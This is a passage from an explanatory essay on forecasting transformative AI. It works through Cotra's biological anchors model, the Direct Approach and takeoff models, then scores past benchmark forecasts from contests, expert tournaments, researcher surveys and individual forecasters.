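Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. She multiplied this by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient, so F is 10¹⁶. The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts words gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run research projects might not get it for years. Her medium range for the horizon length runs from about 17 minutes to 12 days, with a logarithmic midpoint of nine hours, or roughly 3 × 10⁴ seconds. Her median requirement for this range, 3 × 10³⁴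 FLOP, implies about 10¹⁴ trials.

This is one of six "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median and weight of each:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
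| Network, medium horizon | feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | feedback within about 30 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | computation in all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The second step projects how much compute a developer can afford in year t:

C(t) = budget × operations per dollar × efficiency gained since 2020

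The chance that the compute is affordable by then is

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × qᵢ(t)

where wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, and qᵢ(t) is the probability, if that anchor is right, that C(t) is enough. Cotra's best guesses gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. The range was wide even at closer dates. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess for 2036 was 18%, but her conservative assumptions gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%.

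### A simplified version

An example with one number for each input makes the model easier to follow. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the values Cotra used. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that budget doubles every 2.5 years. A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025, according to her revised 2022 estimate, and that number also doubles every 2.5 years. Better methods halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, and this example uses three years.

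The 2025 budget buys 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁸ = 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Five years of better methods make that worth 3.2 times as much, or 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of 2020. After that, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.26 = 2.19

The medium-horizon anchor requires about 2.4 million times the 2025 level of computing power. If computing power grows 2.19-fold a year, reaching that level takes 18.7 years, until about 2044.

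Treating each anchor as a single number gives a 5% chance of having enough compute in 2025, 20% in 2036, 30% in 2039, 60% in 2044 and 80% in 2053. The 2053 date allows for Cotra's limit on spending, 1% of the largest economy's output, which the budget reaches in about 2047. In the full model each anchor is a spread of values, so the chance rises smoothly. The revised price also makes the dates above two or three years earlier than the original price would.

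Grok 4's training run in 2025 cost roughly $0.8 billion, about what Cotra had expected, but it used only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the starting amount in the example. Most of the difference comes from the revised price, which was too optimistic. Starting from Grok 4's compute instead would delay the 2044 date by less than three years.

### The number that came from image classification

The rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. Cotra took it mainly from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing power needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet halved every 16 months. She also used a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, most of them outside machine learning, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

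Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can't work directly on improving a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as they can with an ImageNet score, and that such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on the halving time than on any other major part of her forecasting model, and that many readers would want to change it.

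The next table changes only this number in the simplified version. The faster rate also applies to the years from 2020 to 2025, so it raises the starting point as well as the slope.

| Compute needed halves every | Source of the rate | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | within Cotra's range | 2036 | 2044 | 2053 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 2032 | 2037 | 2043 |
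| 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | 2029 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 7.6 months | a threefold gain each year, Epoch AI's later figure | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |

Cotra's adjustment to the ImageNet figure alone delays the medium-horizon date by seven years. Replacing her rate with the later vision estimate makes it 11 years earlier, although both rates ultimately come from networks that classify the same photographs.

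Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, used 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to the unadjusted ImageNet rate. He also allowed up to four years between the compute becoming affordable and a transformative effect on the economy. The dates in the table don't include this delay.

A forecast can assume faster algorithmic progress and still give a later date for advanced AI. In 2022, forecasters with strong track records expected the compute needed to match AlexNet's score to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra did. But they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years. When Hadshar put these inputs into Cotra's model, the median forecast moved to about 2090. The forecasters also expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which had already proved too low by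 2023.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which uses a scaling law for text instead of a comparison with brains. It estimates how much text a human judge would need to read to tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. If a whole scientific paper isn't enough, the model can probably do much of a scientist's work.

The link to compute is the model's loss. The part above the irreducible floor measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge, so halving it doubles the length of text the judge needs. Epoch AI's ranges centre on a task of about 21,000 tokens and a human judge who needs 53 times as much text as a perfect one. The perfect judge would then need about 400 tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge has to be 90% sure after starting from even odds. That takes ln 9 = 2.2 units of evidence, so the excess loss per token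 must fall to

2.2 / 400 = 0.0055

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models gives a requirement of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to imitate human writing this closely, assuming the best balance between model size and training text. This happens to match Cotra's medium-horizon figure. Epoch AI considers such a figure an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate research that take less computation than imitating human writing that closely. It therefore shortens the distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest training run at the time, by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the requirement in this example to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

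The Direct Approach starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of ImageNet networks to estimate algorithmic progress, and uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, changing only this rate from the low end of the interval to the high end moves the medium-horizon date from 2037 to 2028.

Epoch AI then multiplies the rate by a factor for how well progress in vision carries over to a transformative model. The factor comes from a staff poll, and its median in the published simulation is 0.66. Applied to 0.4, it gives 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, a halving about every 14 months, which would put the simplified medium-horizon date at 2036 instead of 2033. (The appendix still uses a base rate of 0.55, from an earlier poll, and with the same factor that comes to 0.36.)

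The Direct Approach produced a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The long tail comes partly from limits on spending and on total algorithmic gains. Epoch AI presented the result as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as the authors' overall view.

### Was the 2050 forecast wrong?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander judges that Cotra got most of the model right but one number badly wrong. Comparing her inputs with data from Epoch AI, he finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute but assumed that methods would improve about 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%. By his account, the models projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

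The simplified version supports the claim that this one input could explain most of the miss. A threefold yearly gain moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2031. Starting from Grok 4's actual compute and using the full 10.7-fold growth gives mid-2030. John Crox got the same result in 2025 by putting Epoch AI's figures into a successor to Cotra's model. However, *Takeoff speeds update*, which reports the same date, gives a second reason for it. Tests and surveys suggested that AI could already do roughly 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, which lowered the estimate of how much compute full automation needs.

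Calling the original forecast a failure of one parameter has two problems. First, the threefold figure is disputed, as experiments on small language models found that better methods and data together gave a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year. Second, transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the predicted date. Alexander judges the error by comparing the original forecast with current ones, which could also be wrong.

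His explanation for Cotra's low estimate is also only partly convincing. He says AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that progress can be ten times faster on a hard one, but nearly all of that difference comes from ImageNet scores above 88%, which are unreliable. Cotra slowed the ImageNet rate further, and any such rate is very uncertain, which is enough to explain a large error.

Cotra's use of a single value for the rate also made the forecast too confident. Hobbhahn had criticised this, and Alexander agrees that giving each such input a range would have shown how much the forecast depended on it. Another early critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had warned that the elaborate model might depend on just one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist was thinking mainly of the falling price of computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing.

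### Arguments over the anchors

Other critics reject the anchors themselves. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. In the simplified version, removing the lifetime and evolution anchors does keep the median in 2044.

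*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that a forecast isn't trustworthy just because its errors might cancel. It imagines an economist whose forecast for next year's growth includes the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other. Even if the two cancelled, a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. Averaging reduces error when several methods measure the same quantity with independent noise, but it helps much less when the forecaster doesn't know which quantity matters.

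*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* records that the economist David Roodman's main criticism in 2020 was of this "ecumenical" approach. If the anchors were independent measurements of one requirement, the forecaster would give more weight to the more precise ones, and the combined range would be narrower than any single one. Cotra instead treated them as rival hypotheses and took a weighted mix of them, which keeps the range wide. That seems the better choice here, since a lifetime of learning and a billion years of evolution can't both be the right measure of the same training run, but it means the weights have to be set by judgement.

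Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argued that a new approach to AI would probably make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such change has happened, since progress has mostly followed measurable trends in compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts models that spend more computing on each answer as such a change. GPT-5 took perhaps two or three times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it gave a large one-off gain but did not replace growth in training compute. Both could be right, and a one-off gain worth two years still matters when the forecast date is only a few years away.

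A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have shaped Cotra's forecast, and that she would have offset a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by changing other inputs. Alexander objects that she had almost no other data on algorithmic progress. The commenter points out that in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 through about five other changes, so the model could have produced earlier dates. Outsiders can't easily test whether social pressure played a role, but because Cotra published her inputs, they could find the weak one.

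Before any of these results, Karnofsky had offered the most modest defence of the method, arguing in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it was useful for setting limits on the date. On that reading, its main finding was that even very demanding assumptions left a good chance of transformative AI this century. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he also thought the method's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, partly because less advanced AI might earn money and help researchers, bringing the final training run forward. Cotra's basic model left out the help to researchers.

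### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI doubles the rate at which methods improve from the start of 2027, while budgets and prices follow the same trends, the medium-horizon date moves from 2033 to 2030 in the simplified version with a nine-month halving time. A fivefold speed-up moves it to 2029. Overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier because hardware and budgets don't speed up with the methods.

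The speed-up could also grow. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, it comes sooner and progress accelerates; if it takes more, progress slows. Experiments also need chips, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the research done.

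Tom Davidson built this feedback into a model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew steadily at 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap would take about seven years. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the gap closes in about three years in Davidson's model, as AI takes over more of the work of improving software and chips. According to Alexander, adding the feedback moved the median date for advanced AI from 2053 to 2043.

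*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, builds on Cotra's and Davidson's work but drops the comparison with brains. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version of the model, the forecaster chooses how long a task the Automated Coder must be able to complete, then uses the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute required.

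The group's earlier version, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, converts automation into speed using a progress multiplier, which is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the pace with people alone. With a multiplier of 10, people working with AI find in one month the methods that people alone would find in ten. The forecasters estimate the multiplier at each milestone, and a simulation fills in the values between. Most of the uncertainty comes from these estimates, because they describe AI systems that nobody had measured.

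The group has revised its dates often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up developers' work.

The largest change came on November 10, in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both milestones are more demanding than the Automated Coder, so these dates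 can't be compared directly with those in the earlier updates.

### Two laboratories with different results

The main evidence behind the November update was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days before the update, found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the gain to AI.

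If compute and methods had each supplied about half of past progress, and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. In the simplified version with a nine-month halving time, doubling the pace from 2027 brings the medium-horizon date forward by almost three years.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

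AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If coding takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes only 1.25 times as fast. Researchers spend the rest of their time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. To double the pace, AI has to halve the total time research takes, or make each experiment more productive.

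Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, later gave a different impression from the October figures. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have meant something that the figures didn't measure, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. His remark included no number, so it is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the index was the company's own and covered an earlier period.

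Anthropic's position is also more cautious than METR's headline figure might suggest. On November 10 the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A forecaster could reasonably give AI-accelerated research a large role in the next few years without applying Anthropic's doubling to the whole field. One way is to run the model at a steady pace and at a doubled pace, then weight the two results. In the simplified version, equal weights would put half the probability for the medium-horizon anchor near 2030 and half near 2033. That three-year gap is small compared with the 17 years between the short- and long-horizon dates at Cotra's original rate, so the compute requirement remains the larger uncertainty.

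## Asking people for forecasts and scoring them

Even an elaborate model like Cotra's depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the weights and the rate of progress. A forecaster can also skip the model and ask people directly how high a score will go or when something will happen. By late 2026, enough of these AI forecasts could be checked against outcomes to show how accurate they were.

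### Writing a question and scoring the answer

People can score a forecast only if they later agree on what happened. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest that asked for the highest accuracy anyone had credibly claimed for any AI system on a named benchmark by a stated date. One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Soon after one deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on it for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Despite the contest's wording, commenters on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) disagreed about whether such a result should count, because a short script can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand options.

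For a yes-or-no question the answer is a probability p. Two common ways to score it are

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower Brier scores are better, and so are log scores closer to zero. Both rules are "proper", meaning people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Scoring by the plain distance between p and the outcome is not proper, because people can improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

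Take the question of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which people answered in 2022. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given that outcome 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%. Treated as a yes-or-no question, it scores like this:

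| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| Someone who answers 50% to everything | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

One question is too few to judge a forecaster, because someone who knows nothing can easily win on it. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% still happen about once in 43 times. Large sets of questions help, and AI has made them easier to produce. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and to resolve them several months later.

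A benchmark score needs a range instead of a single probability. If a range from l to u is supposed to contain the result half the time, a proper penalty is

(u − l) + 4 × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020), and the crowd's middle range for June 2021 was 86.46% to 87.05%. The result was 86.78%, inside the range, so the penalty is just the width, 0.59. A companion question asked about PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every pixel in a photograph. The crowd's range was 58.94 to 59.01 and the result was 60.50, so the penalty is the width plus four times the miss, or 0.07 + 4 × 1.49 = 6.03. A range of 58 to 61 would have had a penalty of only 3. The crowd seems to have stuck to the existing record because no new results appeared while the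 question was open. A better result came out after it closed, in line with the trend of the previous several years.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. About 60 to 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The language benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The vision benchmarks were accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the model, and Something-Something v2, in which a model names the action in a short video. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

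These were the results after the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% range? | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no | +0.45 |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked images | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes | −0.18 |

If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. The questions weren't fully independent, since one better language model can raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

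The 2021 forecasts for MATH were also too low for later years. Forecasters expected a top score of about 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt had found the 52% surprisingly high. The best score was already 69.6% in June 2023, and by 2025 a model had scored over 97% on a 500-question subset. The best MMLU score in June 2023 was 86.4%. On attacked images, models did not reach the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023.

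People may have underestimated progress on MATH but judged vision about right because the vision benchmarks had years of slow progress to extrapolate from, while MATH was new and few teams had tried it. The best MATH score when people made their forecasts was 6.9%. The jump that followed had a precedent in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster facing a new benchmark could collect such cases and see how often scores jump in the first year. I expect this would help more than sorting benchmarks into vision and language.

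Timing also contributed to the size of the MATH miss. The 50.3% result, from Google's Minerva model, came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been slightly too high.

Weak incentives may have contributed to the error, since the average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast. Even so, Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

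In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result was again far outside their range. He had noticed that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from combining two published advances.

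Steinhardt had also written down that he expected the gains on MATH to come from better prompting, more training on mathematics and larger models, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and that a new model could have less specialised training than the old one. A ranking based on two benchmarks is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Private information matters too. One participant stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

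### Crowds on image classification

Metaculus offers a longer run of vision forecasts. On ImageNet, the crowd expected 87% for January 2022 and the result was 88.3%, according to Metaculus. These questions must have excluded most networks trained on outside pictures, which had passed 90% a year earlier. The site also asked about a combined index of image-classification results:

| Date | Crowd forecast | Result |
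|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 116 | 118.29 |
| January 2022 | 124 | 121.13 |
| February 2023 | 131 | 128.94 |

The June 2021 figures come from Metaculus' *Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), and the later ones from follow-up questions on Metaculus in 2021. All three forecasts were off by about 2%, first too low and then too high.

The Metaculus crowd forecasts ImageNet accuracy of 93.7% in a question that resolves on December 13, 2026. That is a 6.3% error rate, almost the same as the 6.4% from extending the halving trend of the eight-year record. The actual record is still 8.9%, so both forecasts seem too optimistic by about the same amount.

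Open Philanthropy reviewed the wider set of AI questions on Metaculus after 69 of 111 had resolved. The crowd narrowly beat chance, and did worse than it usually does on numerical questions. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year, though most came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Experts and superforecasters

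The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. It also produced the cautious spending forecasts that pushed Cotra's model to about 2090. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened on the AI benchmarks:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
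|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The average log score is −1.55 for the experts and −2.60 for the superforecasters, which means the experts gave about 2.8 times as much probability to the actual outcomes.

The experts may have forecast AI better because they understood it better, or just because they were more optimistic about technology. The climate questions give some reason to suspect optimism. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. The AI and climate experts were different people, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but in both fields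 the experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-term accuracy so far and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, had argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, because their reputations rest mostly on questions that resolve much sooner.

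The institute's newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Most of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, so there is little to score yet. One exception is whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which happened in September 2026. The median expert had given it a 60% chance. That earns a good Brier score of 0.16, even though 60% over 15 years implies a constant chance of only about 6% a year. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one during 2025. He gets a worse score of 0.36, though he missed by only nine months. A forecaster with a poor sense of timing can still score well on a question with a single distant deadline.

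In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's medians for AI benchmarks in 2030 are also low, but a forecaster who uses only the medians will miss large disagreements within the panel. For example, a quarter of superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% by then on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.

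### A survey that got the benchmarks nearly right

Forecasters did much better on 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people around the start of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
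| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The starting values include OpenAI's o3, announced while the survey was under way. Some people answered before seeing its scores.)

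A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on every row except the last. The revenue miss is the most interesting, because these forecasters were more bullish about AI than almost anyone. An outdated starting figure caused part of the miss. The better figure was $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later. One possible reason is that someone can predict high benchmark scores and still doubt that the scores mean much for real work.

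### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, asked a broader population, people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These are the years by which their combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people:

| Survey | Responses | At every task | In every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

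The forecast date for tasks hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and probably contributed to the shift.

The columns can't both be right. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. Different people answered the two versions, and the word "occupation" may have made respondents think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate. People also give later dates when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability.

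The newer expert panel had a similar problem. One question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events, but the first write-up treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected the error.

The 2016 survey's shorter-range milestones are easier to check. Researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models did so about three years early. They expected AI to match the best people in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, around 2050. That now looks far too late, because *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several systems had perfect scores at this year's Olympiad. Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, which takes both vision and a robot's hands, was expected around 2022 but came later.

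### Three forecasts made in public

Some people published forecasts outside any contest. In mid-2022, Gwern published predictions for the next two years of deep learning. Someone else evaluated them in October 2024, and Gwern has since added notes on which ones held up. Gwern expected video to be the next medium that models would learn to generate, through a developer that probably wouldn't release its model, and OpenAI's Sora fits that well. Generated music arrived too. Gwern listed automated theorem proving only as a "perhaps", and its best year was 2026, after the two-year period had ended.

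The miss that Gwern calls most important was expecting the technology giants to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT then set off a race to do so. On vision, Gwern predicted that the largest models would simply turn out to resist adversarial images, but later wrote that this was unproven and that researchers had dropped the line of work. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images improved slowly over those years. Because Gwern gave few probabilities, nobody can compute a score, and the number of hits depends on how strictly the reader judges the predictions.

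Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, did give numbers. They concern AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work:

| Forecast made in | By 2028 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2024 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

All the probability Irpan added to the years before 2035 came out of the following decade. He reasoned that such AI would come soon if scaling continued and would take a long time if it stopped. In 2020 he had also made himself describe how it could happen quickly, with a popular app bringing in revenue that would pay for larger models. He judged this unlikely, but by 2024 he saw that it had happened. The exercise gave him something specific to watch for, though it didn't produce an accurate probability.

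*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) put the chance of human-level general AI within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%. It argued that nothing ground-breaking had happened since the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, that technologies usually improve smoothly, and that more money can't speed up research much if talented researchers are scarce. It also rejected the idea that ignorance justifies an estimate of 10%, because anyone who gave 10% to every dramatic possibility would end up nearly certain that at least one was about to happen.

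That last argument is still good. The one about money looks weaker now, because spending on computing took the field so far. In the comments, a reader named Matthew put the probability at 20% or more by 2030 and offered to bet on nearer milestones, including high-school mathematics and news articles that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. Those milestones were reached well within the decade. The sceptics didn't necessarily disagree about them, though, and thought the hard part was coordinating many skills in one system.

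The main forecast's deadline is late 2028. If we ignore the difference in deadlines, a 1.5% forecast will get a log score of −4.20 if such AI arrives and −0.02 if it doesn't, while a 20% forecast will get −1.61 or −0.22. Anyone who now puts the chance above about 7% should expect the 20% forecast to score better, and the AI Futures Project's current estimates are far above 7%.

These three are a poor sample of what people believed. Gwern and Irpan are widely read and revisited their own predictions, and people who were badly wrong have less reason to do that. The 2018 post helps balance the sample because it argued the other way and gave a number.

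### Did judgement beat extrapolation?

In the tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. However, many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

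Results on AI benchmarks are more mixed. For attacked CIFAR-10 images, repeating the known record of about 66% would have beaten the contest's forecast of 70.4%. For MATH in 2022, predicting no change would have been even less accurate than the crowd's forecast. A year later, assuming another jump in log-odds as large as the one from 6.9% to 50.3% would have given a forecast of 93% for June 2023. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a crowd median of 76.3%, much closer to the actual 69.6%. People were useful there because they could see that Minerva's leap to 50.3% was a one-off, though they had not helped to predict it.

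A sensible procedure is to start with the trend, ask several forecasters for a range and a reason to depart from the trend, and take the median. Some of the forecasters can now be AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached that conclusion in July 2026, although it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate their performance. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

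Unlike a person, an AI forecaster can be backtested thousands of times, each time with only the information available on a past date. This works only if the model didn't learn the outcome in training, which is the contamination problem again. Backtesting a ten-year forecast would require a model trained only on text from 2016 or earlier, and with so little recent text, that model would be a much weaker forecaster.

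## From benchmark scores to use in hospitals and on roads

People who ask for AI forecasts often care less about benchmark scores than about effects, such as how many radiologists hospitals will employ or how many cars will drive themselves. A forecaster can project the scores correctly and still get these effects wrong, because a benchmark tests only one task under fixed conditions. A hospital also needs a system that works on its own scanners, an insurer willing to cover mistakes, and someone to talk to patients. Radiology and driving have used vision systems the longest, so they provide the best record of how scores relate to effects.

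### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

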